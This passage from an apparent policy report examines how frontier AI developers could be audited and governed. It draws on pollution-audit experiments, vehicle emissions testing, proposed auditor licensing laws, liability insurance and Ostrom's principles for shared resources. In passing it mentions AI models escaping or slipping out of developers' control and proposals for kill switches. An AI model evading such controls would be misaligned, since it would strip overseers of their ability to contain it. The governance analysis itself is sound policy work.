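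That pattern fits how the regulator punished offenders. When a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities less than 10 percent of the time. For factories above ten times the limit, it did so more than 70 percent of the time. The factories that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and her colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so they couldn't measure how much each part contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they didn't test it separately against a control group. They also thought that each part depended on the others. An auditor who gets higher pay without checks can keep the money and change nothing, while one who faces checks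 but still depends on the factory for business has a reason to stay lenient.

The reform cost about $1,300 per factory and, by the researchers' tentative estimate, brought about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. But the trial lasted only two years, and over time the people who repeat the measurements might start colluding with the auditors.

### When auditors compete for customers

Having more auditors may not fix a cosy relationship between one auditor and its client, because an auditor's customers don't always want accuracy. For example, a driver who takes an old car for an emissions test wants it to pass.

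Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Differences between the cars were very unlikely to explain this. Leniency increased with each additional competitor up to about the sixth. Newly opened garages, which had few regular customers, were the most willing to pass cars improperly, while garages whose customers were unlikely to leave were less willing.

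Regulating the price doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient. Where the state fixes the fee for a vehicle test, garages can't compete by charging less, so they have more reason to compete on leniency. Satisfied drivers return for repairs and servicing, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year to a garage. In Gujarat, the flat fee might have achieved very little if factories had been able to replace their auditors.

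Competition raised pass rates most for the cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate. Inspectors plug newer cars into a computer that reads their fault codes, but a mechanic can temporarily adjust an older car to get it through a tailpipe test, or test a different car in its place. Tightening the standard may not help much. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state lowered its emission limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect.

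The New York study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because it didn't assign competitors at random. But Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar pattern in bond ratings, which rose after a third rating agency entered the market. Bond ratings resemble AI audits more closely than exhaust tests do, because they too are opinions about how likely a rare disaster is.

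### What carries over to AI

The incentive is almost the same in AI. A developer that can pick its auditor will tend to prefer one that finds less. The problem may be worse, because auditors have so few clients. A garage that loses one driver has hundreds of others, but the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so an audit firm could lose a third of its income by offending one.

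Repeating the measurement is much harder in AI audits than in Gujarat, where a second team could take another sample from the same pipe ten days later. A second team of AI auditors can rerun a test on the same saved checkpoint, and governments should use such reruns. But two honest teams may get different results, and repeating a test can't show whether a developer's thresholds are sensible.

The small number of AI audits also makes it hard to judge an auditor's accuracy. The Gujarat researchers could rank auditors because they had readings from hundreds of factories for several pollutants, while an AI auditor may have only two clients. Planting faults, as suggested earlier, could supply more evidence if enough are planted. An auditor who finds only half of all faults has a 25 percent chance of finding both of two planted ones, which would make it appear perfect. With 20 planted faults, its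 chance of finding 16 or more is below 1 percent.

Gujarat's regulator could also act on an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories in the study. A developer facing a fine of at most $1 million has much less to fear from an honest report, so better auditing would probably change its behaviour less.

Even so, leniency could be expensive. In the invented case used throughout this report, developers miss 60 percent of dangerous runs. Suppose a thorough auditor would find half of those, and the developer fixes whatever the auditor reports. The share missed then falls to 30 percent. If the auditor leaves out 40 percent of what it finds, the share falls only to 42 percent. With one dangerous run a year and $100 billion of harm from each one missed, those omissions cost society an average of $12 billion a year.

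A levy on developers could pay for assigned auditors, and it would be trivial compared with the cost of training. Each assignment should probably last several years. Duflo and her colleagues suggested longer terms for complicated work, such as auditing a company's accounts, where a newcomer needs time to learn the client's systems. An assigned auditor would also need a legal right of access, since it couldn't rely on the goodwill a developer shows an auditor it has invited. It would have to be banned from selling the developer anything else.

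Whoever assigns auditors to companies has power over both. A government could send a hostile team to a company it disliked and a friendly one to a donor. Drawing lots among qualified auditors would prevent most of this, though the government would still decide who qualified.

### Private overseers with a public licence

Most current proposals keep a market for auditors and rely on the state to police it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called their version "regulatory markets". A government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for their business, and the government can withdraw the licence of any regulator that fails to maintain standards. Dean Ball, before he joined OpenAI, argued for a similar arrangement called "private governance"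 and likened it to bank supervision, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, turned his idea into model legislation. The licensed overseers are now called independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

The case for such a market is that legislators and agencies know less about frontier models than developers do, and any test they write into a rule soon goes out of date. Private overseers could hire specialists, try different testing methods and drop those that stopped working. Developers would gain from choosing an overseer that found real problems quickly and didn't waste their engineers' time.

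The obvious worry is that this arrangement resembles New York's garages, which also held state licences and competed for customers while the state set the outcome it wanted. Competition among overseers produces better methods only if the government can tell a good overseer from a lenient one. The state could at least have measured the pollution from car exhaust, but the outcome that matters most with AI is the absence of a catastrophe, and even a careless overseer can go for years without a catastrophe.

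In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread, to study how a government could keep overseers alert. They warned that paying overseers only when they catch unsafe behaviour can fail, because developers learn to adjust their behaviour to how closely they are watched. They proposed paying overseers by default and withholding payment only when the government finds that an overseer missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

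If careful checking leads developers to behave better, overseers find fewer faults and earn less from a fixed bounty, so they have less reason to keep checking carefully. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful checking costs an overseer an extra $2 million per audit and raises its chance of finding a dangerous fault by 50 percentage points. If 5 percent of audits involve such a fault, the bounty has to be $80 million for careful checking to pay. If developers then behave better and the share drops to 1 percent, the bounty has to rise to $400 million.

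Under the alternative rule, the overseer earns a steady income, but the rule also depends on somebody discovering what the overseer missed. Suppose the fee is $20 million, 5 percent of audits involve a dangerous fault, and the government later discovers 40 percent of the faults that overseers miss. Careful checking then costs $2 million but protects only $200,000 of the fee on average. If the government also plants a fault in one audit out of four, and always knows whether the overseer found it, careful checking protects another $2.5 million and becomes worthwhile. The government therefore can't leave all the technical work to the market, because it needs enough skill of its own to plant a convincing fault.

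### California and Connecticut build the market first

California has begun licensing auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Mondaq describes the two laws as the first state framework for AI auditors.

AB 1405 covers everyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law. From January 2029, these auditors must register with the state's Government Operations Agency. They can't take a job where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They can't evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and was responsible for what is being audited. In each report, they must describe its limits and state whether the client followed its own safety standards. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for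 breaking these rules.

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier for auditors. An auditor that demonstrates expertise in assessing AI risks can become an IVO, and must then report its methods and funding sources to the agency and the legislature every year. A developer that hires an IVO may gain an advantage if it is sued over harm from its model, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Supporters had earlier sought a stronger reward, which AI Frontiers described as a shield from liability for developers that met the standards of an accredited private body.

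Treating an audit as evidence in court is safer than making it a complete shield. A complete shield would have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient IVO, because any certificate would have protected them equally well. With evidence, a court can ask how good the audit was, and a certificate from an auditor with a poor reputation may offer little protection. But developers can't be sure how much an audit would help them, and many may decide that a voluntary audit isn't worth the risk of a bad result.

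These rules cover conflicts of interest outside the audit contract, such as owning shares in the client or having recently worked there. The contract itself creates a larger conflict, because the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's old system also had certification, rotation and penalties.

Newsom wanted to go further within days. An executive order of 18 September brought forward some of the deadlines, so the agency has to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027 and start registering auditors during that year. The order also told the agency to consult national experts and make recommendations by 16 November on four ideas:

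- placing IVOs inside frontier developers' offices
- having IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government has verified
- making developers report incidents in which they lose control of a model

Verifying the safety frameworks would do the most to turn a voluntary market into real oversight, particularly if California made verification compulsory. Who picks the IVO would then matter much more than it does now.

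In the spring, Connecticut passed an AI law that includes a multi-year pilot. According to AI Frontiers, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would give companies some, but not full, protection in court. Officials could watch five IVOs closely, but in New York, a fifth competing inspection garage still made the others more lenient. Garages and AI auditors differ too much to predict the same result in Connecticut, but the state could learn something useful by having a second IVO repeat part of each audit and publishing how often the two disagreed.

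### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would make the audits compulsory. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. They introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, after a discussion draft under another name, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. The bill was still in committee in September.

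The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets up two kinds of audit for two sizes of company, with size measured over the previous three years.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
| Question | Has the developer followed its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards good enough? |
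| Who may do it | A competent third party | An organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed |
| Who selects it | The developer | The developer |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Rule on fees | Payment can't depend on the result | None in the bill itself |

Requiring both kinds of audit avoids the gap that Illinois will have, where a company with a weak framework can pass.

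A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of their methods. The Under Secretary would write the rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing an IVO's sources of funding, and those rules could limit fees. But the developer "shall retain" its own IVO, so it would choose its auditor from those the Under Secretary had licensed.

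Several other provisions would make leniency harder. The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft first. If new information undermined an earlier clean finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the work. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" the first, which is the nearest thing in the bill to Gujarat's repeat checks. This power would be much more effective if the law required a different IVO to repeat a random share of assessments each year, so that no auditor could be sure of avoiding a check.

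The bill also has a penalty similar to the one Bova and his colleagues recommend. An IVO loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This should keep IVOs alert, provided that officials find out about such failures. But it could also lead an IVO to list every conceivable weakness in every report so that it can always say it gave a warning, leaving the developer to work out which of, say, 200 recommendations matter.

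The threat is weaker because what counts as acceptable is open to argument. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A lenient IVO could defend almost any clean report by estimating the benefits generously. In New York, competition did the most damage to the tests that were easiest to manipulate.

An IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim of death or serious injury can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection makes sense because a small nonprofit could never pay for a disaster and might refuse the work if it were liable, but the protection also keeps L in the formula low. If the licence is worth $60 million to an IVO and the other invented numbers stay the same, the chance of exposure must be above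 20 percent for honesty to be more profitable.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report every year on how many IVOs there were and how independent they were, so Congress would at least learn whether the market was working. But the bill would bar states from imposing their own obligations on developers for auditing, transparency and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the target. California's voluntary IVO tier might survive, because it imposes no obligations on developers. If the federal system turned out to be lenient, states would have lost the power to run a stricter one.

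### Making insurers pay for mistakes

An essay in AI Frontiers, also published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes changing what the assessor stands to lose. Developers would have to carry liability insurance. The insurer would inspect the developer before agreeing to cover it, as an auditor would, but would also pay for the damage if it judged wrongly. The developer would still choose the insurer and pay the premium, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose money even if no official noticed.

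Insurance narrows the gap between private and public losses, and a larger policy narrows it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, saving society an average of $500 million a year. A developer that could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt would save $25 million a year, so it wouldn't buy a safeguard that costs $60 million a year. An insurer with $20 billion of cover at stake would save $100 million, so it would insist on the safeguard or charge more without it. If the safeguard cost $150 million, the insurer wouldn't insist either, although society would still gain from it.

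Insurance can also make a company more careless, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. There is a long dispute over whether the insurer's inspections outweigh it, and Trout (2025) tries to settle the question for frontier AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout works for a company that insures AI systems. The company didn't fund the research, but it would gain if insurance were required.

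Insurers in other industries have a mixed record. Some have enforced safety codes, inspected their clients, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter laws. Others have underpriced risks to win customers, accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions, or encouraged clients to hide information. Trout concludes that insurers can add the most where market pressure does little to discourage carelessness, above all in catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the company's customers. They are less needed when a chatbot gives bad answers, because its developer will fix it to avoid losing users.

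Trout thinks insurers won't play this role for frontier AI unless the government writes the requirement carefully. The reasons in the table's last column come only partly from the article.

| More likely to reduce catastrophic risk | Less likely to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers catastrophes | The policy covers routine claims and excludes catastrophes | Insurers inspect what they may have to pay for |
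| One specialised insurer covers the few large developers | Many general insurers compete for them | A competitor can win business by asking fewer questions |
| The insurer monitors each developer and prices it individually | Every developer pays a similar premium | A flat premium gives no reward for care |
| The developer must buy cover from outside | The developer may use a captive, an insurer that it owns | A captive puts no outsider's money at risk |

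The preference for a single insurer is unusual for an economic argument, but the New York garages help to explain it. Rare disasters make the problem worse. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, an insurer that never inspects anyone has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. Meanwhile, it can charge less than a careful rival and look better run. Its managers may well have left by the time it has to pay a claim.

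Trout would ideally make the single insurer a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters and so have a reason to demand high standards from them, much as the nuclear industry's own insurer did. But the developers would also control the mutual's rules. Since their losses would stop at the policy limit, they might agree on precautions that suited their own finances and left most of the danger to the public, a weakness of any agreement among developers.

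Insurers would also struggle to set premiums. They have decades of figures for house fires but none for an AI catastrophe, so they would have to rely on the same uncertain tests that auditors and agencies use. They could still charge a developer with poorly isolated test machines more than one with good isolation, and that difference matters more for safety than the overall level of premiums. Insurers would need evaluators to check the isolation. If they hired those evaluators themselves, the evaluators would have a client that wanted to hear bad news, unlike auditors paid by the developer.

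No insurer can cover a disaster larger than its capital, and after an irreversible disaster there might be nobody left to pay or collect a claim. An insurer would also owe money only for harm that a court could trace to its client. OpenAI's 80-odd reported losses of control would probably have led to very few claims, though they might have been the best warning available. An insurer could require its clients to report such incidents, but developers would have a reason to count them narrowly to lower their premiums.

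## How far the study of shared resources carries over to AI developers

A mutual insurer that could demand precautions from the developers who owned it would come close to industry self-governance. Ostrom studied people who governed themselves in much this way, and some of the canals and fishing grounds they managed have lasted for centuries. Supporters of self-governance can reasonably ask why AI developers couldn't do the same. The answer depends partly on whether developers share a resource comparable to a canal or fishing ground.

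### What would the developers be sharing?

Most writing on an "AI commons" does not address how to restrain rival developers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists five things that people might hold in common: data, computing, models, knowledge and energy. The examples include cooperatives that pool their members' data, public supercomputers and openly licensed language models. These projects help people build AI together, but they give two rival companies no reason to hold back a dangerous training run. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's ideas to AI agents inside a company, to keep them working towards the company's goals.

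Rival developers might share an interest in preserving the margin of safety before a catastrophe, the industry's reputation, and governments' willingness to leave them alone. Each of these counts as a common-pool resource only if it is hard to stop developers from drawing on it and their use depletes it.

The margin of safety is how much further developers can go before something goes badly wrong. Nobody can easily stop a newcomer with enough chips from using some of it up. It is less clear whether one developer's use leaves less for the others. If five developers each run an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster this year, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 4.9 percent. But one developer taking a risk doesn't prevent another from taking one, whereas a fish that one boat catches is gone for the rest.

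The margin looks more like a fishery if it consists of time. When a developer proves that a powerful new method works, others soon copy it, which leaves everyone less time for safety research before dangerous models arrive. This research rebuilds the margin, somewhat as breeding replenishes a fish stock. But nobody can measure how much margin remains, whereas fishers notice when their catches fall.

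Reputation fits the definition of a shared resource better. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) described a "reputation commons", which exists when outsiders can't tell a careful company from a careless one and blame the whole industry for an accident. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the industry launched its Responsible Care programme. The programme therefore seems to have protected members' reputations, although it did not measurably reduce their pollution.

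Government forbearance is also a shared resource that shrinks when one company causes alarm. Within two weeks of the order against Claude Fable 5, officials had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, though the two cases may have had separate causes. But forbearance is easier to divide than a fishery, because officials can restrict one company and leave the others alone.

A developer can protect the industry's reputation or its freedom from regulation by being careful, but also by hiding incidents or lobbying. Of the three shared resources considered here, only the margin of safety is directly worth protecting for the public's sake, and it fits the definition of a shared resource least well. This limits how far Ostrom's work applies to AI developers, though her findings about how people keep agreements may still be useful.

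### Eight principles, from canals to computing

Ostrom had hoped to find the specific rules that kept shared resources productive. The successful communities had very different rules, so she described eight broader features that their arrangements tended to have. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covers later research on these features and is the source of most of the field examples below.

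| Principle | In a fishery or irrigation system | Counterpart among developers | Does it exist? | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Fishing villages keep outsiders off their grounds | A known group of companies that may train frontier models | Partly: state laws define frontier developers by computing | New entrants, foreign rivals and capable small models |
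| 2. Rules fit local conditions, and duties match benefits | Farmers in a Peruvian village maintain canals in proportion to the land they irrigate | Heavier duties for developers that take larger risks | Partly: some duties depend on revenue | Nobody can measure the risk well, and models change quickly |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Farmers in a Japanese irrigation district revise their daily rules | Developers and the public set the standard together | Barely: each developer writes its own framework | Antitrust law, and no agreed way to represent the public |
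| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | Peruvian farmers water one section at a time, so everyone sees who takes water | Inspectors who answer to all developers and to the public | Partly: evaluators work at two developers | Trade secrets, and developers' control over access |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow | Maine lobster fishers warn an intruder before damaging his traps | Warnings, then fines, then suspension | Barely: New York's maximum fine rises after a first violation | One failure may be final |
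| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Farmers around Valencia, Spain, take water disputes to a weekly court | A panel that rules within days on what a safety promise requires | No: disputes go to the courts, officials or the press | Confidential evidence |
| 7. The state respects users' right to make rules | Turkish law let fishing cooperatives make local arrangements | Legal permission to agree on joint limits | Partly: the law accepts each developer's own framework | Antitrust law |
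| 8. Small bodies sit inside larger ones | Groups on each branch of a canal belong to a body for the whole system | Company, state, national and international rules that support one another | Partly: the layers exist but fit together badly | Rivalry between countries, and plans to override state laws |

Boundaries matter because outsiders benefit when a group restrains itself. If five developers agree to delay their next models by three months, a sixth that was three months behind catches up with them. People in a fishing village can chase a stranger away, but American developers have no comparable power over a start-up, let alone a company in China.

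Ostrom's first principle calls for clear boundaries around who may use a resource. Its critics have pointed out that herding groups in the Sahel share overlapping grazing zones and negotiate access case by case. Developers could similarly admit any company that accepted inspection, which would be fairer to newcomers than a fixed list of members. But they would still need a way to deal with a company that refused.

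Secrecy is a problem even among companies that join. *Governing the Commons for two decades* (Berge and van Laerhoven, 2011) discusses the difference between trusting what people will do and trusting information about what they have done. A developer may believe a rival's promise and still doubt the audit report, especially if the report contradicts what the developer already thinks of that rival. The Peruvian farmers largely avoid this problem because they can see the water. Developers could come closest to this by doing their largest training runs at data centres whose operators log the computing each run uses. The logs would show the size and timing of a run, but not its safeguards.

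### An industry court that the Supreme Court closed

American dress designers built something close to Ostrom's model in the 1930s. Their Fashion Originators' Guild wanted to stop shops from selling cheap copies of members' dresses. Members refused to supply shops that did, and about 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The guild sent inspectors into shops, audited its members' books, fined those who broke the rules and ran its own tribunals, with a right of appeal. Berge and van Laerhoven note that legal scholars took a new interest in the guild after reading Ostrom.

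The Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild in 1941, partly because private companies had set themselves up as a government for their trade. A group of AI developers that persuaded chip makers to boycott a reckless newcomer could face the same objection.

A joint promise to delay large training runs looks legally risky, even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Common tests and shared warnings about escaped agents carry much less legal risk, since neither limits what a company may produce.

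A state can authorise limits that competitors could not lawfully agree on their own. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the US Supreme Court allowed raisin growers to restrict sales under a programme that California had adopted and supervised. Under Ostrom's seventh principle, governments should not interfere with users who make their own rules. That is not enough for AI developers, because a joint limit on training would probably need a government to approve and supervise it.

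### Warnings when one failure may be final

In *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988), James Acheson described how fishers who find a stranger's traps in their territory may first tie a knot around his buoy as a warning. If he keeps coming back, they may destroy his gear. A small first penalty lets someone who made an honest mistake stay on good terms with the group, and one intruder's catch does little lasting damage.

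An unsafe training run could do damage that no later penalty would repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unsafe run has a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster and that inspectors detect half of such runs. If a careless developer gets three warnings and is suspended on the fourth detection, it will complete eight unsafe runs on average, with about an 8 percent chance of disaster. If inspectors suspend it after the first detection, it will complete two on average, with about a 2 percent chance.

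Developers can still use graduated penalties if they separate punishing a violation from halting the training run. An inspector who finds a broken safeguard could halt the run at once, without a fine, until the developer repairs the safeguard. Fines and suspensions could then increase if the developer repeats or conceals violations. Penalties for late reports and missing records can start with a warning, because these rarely cause a disaster by themselves.

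### How strong is the evidence for the principles?

Cox and colleagues examined 91 studies and rated how far each supported the principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Nine mainly theoretical studies averaged 2.33, while the detailed case studies averaged 3.85, so most of the opposition to the principles came from theoretical work rather than fieldwork.

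They also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures where they could, and split three of the principles in two. Many of the original accounts omitted some of the principles, so the row totals differ.

| Feature | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
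| 2. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2. Duties match benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4. Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Cheap dispute resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. State recognition | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
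| 8. Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Each feature was more common in successful communities than in failed ones. The difference was large for accountable monitors and for duties that match benefits. It was smallest for nested layers, where Cox and colleagues could not rule out chance at the usual 5 percent level.

This pattern may partly reflect which communities researchers study. Ostrom derived the principles largely from arrangements that had lasted, and a group that fell apart in its first year seldom leaves records. The later review includes many failures, which reduces this bias, but those groups still survived long enough, or failed visibly enough, for a researcher to write about them.

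Researchers who know Ostrom's principles may also find them everywhere, though the review found slightly more support for the principles in the 31 studies that never mentioned them than in the 60 that set out to assess them. Cause and effect are harder to separate. In a study of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards once the trees were already disappearing. Elsewhere, a thriving community may find it easier to pay for monitors and hold meetings.

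The result on accountable monitors could mislead AI developers if they take it as support for auditors who answer to the companies they inspect. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal. In one, households paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards and users did not supervise them, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study. But in Gujarat, auditors answered to the factories they inspected, and they reported false readings. Villagers want to hear about overcutting because they will run out of wood, but a factory owner would rather not know about smoke that drifts over other people's homes, and developers are often in the factory owner's position.

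### Talk, fines and both together

In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested agreements and penalties in the laboratory, where they could control what each player had. Groups of eight students played for real money. In each round, every player received 25 tokens to divide between a private market with a fixed return and a shared market where the return per token fell as the group put in more. The yields below are the group's extra profit from the shared market, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

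| Conditions | Yield | Yield after the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | 21% | Not applicable |
| One discussion | 55% | Not applicable |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | Not applicable |
| Fines but no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, after which the group rejected fines | 56% | Not applicable |
| One discussion, after which the group adopted fines | 93% | 90% |

Players had to pay a fee to fine someone. Groups that had no discussion fined one another so often that the fining cost more than the improvement it brought, leaving them worse off than groups with no fines at all. Talking helped even though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that talked and then adopted fines did best by far, and they rarely needed to use them.

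Those groups had chosen fines themselves, so they may have been more cooperative from the start. Talk also worked less well when more was at stake. Groups that talked repeatedly reached almost the full yield when each member had 10 tokens, but only 73 percent of it when each had 25 and could do more damage. Frontier developers face much larger temptations than either group of students.

The experiment suggests that a single signing ceremony, like the one for the White House Accord, should achieve less among AI developers than regular meetings with penalties the members have agreed on. Such meetings raise legitimate antitrust concerns, however. The experiment also differed from AI development in two ways. A computer gave the players accurate reports of how much the group had put into the shared market, and developers have no equivalent. Players who overused that market hurt only one another,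 whereas developers could also harm people outside their group.

### What changes when the resource is global

Some researchers expected Ostrom's findings to apply on a much larger scale. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that shared resources follow a similar logic for villages and for countries, and that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation. Ostrom later listed some difficulties, which P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons* summarises. People find it harder to take part in decisions in large groups, cultures differ, and change is faster. People who ruin the planet also cannot move to another one.

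In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) worked through the list of principles and asked what would have to change to apply them to global resources and the risks of new technologies. According to Berge and van Laerhoven, he calls such risks "common-pool hazards", which a technology creates when its use endangers people who don't use it. In the local cases Ostrom studied, at most a few thousand people used a resource. They knew they were using it, shared a culture and suffered together if it failed. They could also learn from mistakes, because the fish or the grass grew back within a lifetime. Climate change, by contrast, is a side effect of what millions or billions of people do for other reasons. Much of the damage falls on other continents or later generations, and it may never be undone.

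Frontier AI has features of both local and global shared resources. Frontier developers are few, and many are based in California, so they could negotiate more easily than the fishers of Alanya did. But the possible harm is a global side effect of their work and may be permanent. Stern thought that drawing boundaries around users made no sense for a global resource. It makes some sense for frontier training because very few companies can afford it, although that will change if the necessary computing gets much cheaper.

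Stern's other revisions fit AI well. He extended the principle on participation to everyone with an interest in the resource or at risk from its use, and wanted monitors to be independent of the users and accountable to that wider group. Ostrom asked higher authorities to let local people make their own rules. Stern also asked them to provide help and knowledge, and in some matters to restrict local freedom, since users might otherwise push their costs onto others.

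He also added principles that villages needed less. Someone should pay for research into how the resource works, rather than leave it all to the users. Scientists should discuss the results with the people affected, because everyone has a motive to read uncertain findings in their own favour. The rules should include a plan for changing them. An AI agreement would need all of this, particularly since a developer under pressure to release a model will be tempted to treat an ambiguous test result as favourable.

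There is little evidence at this scale. Cox and colleagues did not analyse large systems, though they thought it plausible that matching costs to benefits, broad participation, dispute resolution and nested layers of governance would still help. Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014), in *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, compared five large cases, including the Rhine, Atlantic bluefin tuna and the agreement to protect the ozone layer. The cases are too few and too different to show how much each principle contributed.

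### A well-run club can still harm outsiders

The most serious objection to applying Ostrom's work to AI is that the villagers she studied bore most of the losses from their own overuse. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued in 1992 that her successful communities worked because their members were vulnerable to one another, and that this explained why some groups could meet her principles and others couldn't. AI developers are vulnerable to one another in business, but most people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe are not developers.

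Developers who keep every promise to each other and catch every cheat may still reject a worthwhile safeguard if they expect most of the harm it prevents to fall on other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a group is considering a safeguard that would cost its members $1 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safeguard would save society an average of $2 billion a year. If the members expect to bear 5 percent of the harm, they would save only $100 million a year, so the group would reject it. It would adopt only safeguards that save society more than 20 times what they cost.

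A well-organized group of AI developers might also do damage that divided rivals couldn't. It could agree to keep incidents quiet, shut out competitors or fight regulation together. Stern gives the example of parts of the American coal and oil industries, which promoted opposition to climate science to block limits on emissions. Some legal scholars had a related worry about the villages Ostrom studied, because a community that manages its pasture well can still treat its women badly.

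Self-interest would still lead a club of AI developers to prevent some harm, including scandals that hurt every member's sales. It would give the club the least reason to prevent rare disasters and harms that victims can't trace to a developer, which are among the main reasons for overseeing training.

### Can nested rules and outside seats fix it?

Defenders of Ostrom's approach can reply that she never recommended leaving users entirely alone. Her eighth principle places small groups inside larger ones, so a state can set limits that a club of developers has to respect. In the invented example, suppose that liability rules, compulsory insurance and fines made the members bear 60 percent of the expected harm. The safeguard would then save them $1.2 billion a year and cost $1 billion, so the club would have its own reason to adopt it and to report members who didn't.

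Developers could properly use their knowledge to decide how to isolate a test machine or which logs to share, while a public body decided how much risk was acceptable. The ozone agreement divided the work in a similar way. Governments limited the chemicals that a small number of companies made, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and revised the limits as scientists learned more. But because governments set the limits, the agreement's success is poor evidence that the companies would have restrained themselves.

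Outside representation could also help if the outsiders have power. On a nine-member board with five developers, the four public members can lose every vote. Requiring a majority of each side to approve a new standard would give them more influence. Cox and colleagues mention critics who found that local elites or officials had taken over participation in some villages, so that meetings took place but decided little. The same could happen on a developers' board if its public members had no staff or depended on the companies for information.

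Choosing those members is also difficult, because the people at risk may include nearly everyone alive and many not yet born, and no organisation represents them all. An elected legislature has the best claim to appoint members, but only on behalf of its own country. It could choose people from groups with different stakes, such as hospitals, insurers, security researchers and workers, and publish any disagreements among them.

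The state may also represent outsiders badly. Berge and van Laerhoven describe Oran Young's argument that public control fails in its own ways, including gridlock, capture by organised interests and agencies that defend old rules. A weak state might therefore approve standards that suit the members of a developers' club. An outer layer of oversight helps only if the overseers know enough to disagree with the companies and can enforce their decisions.

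### A verdict on each principle

| Principle | Verdict for AI developers | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
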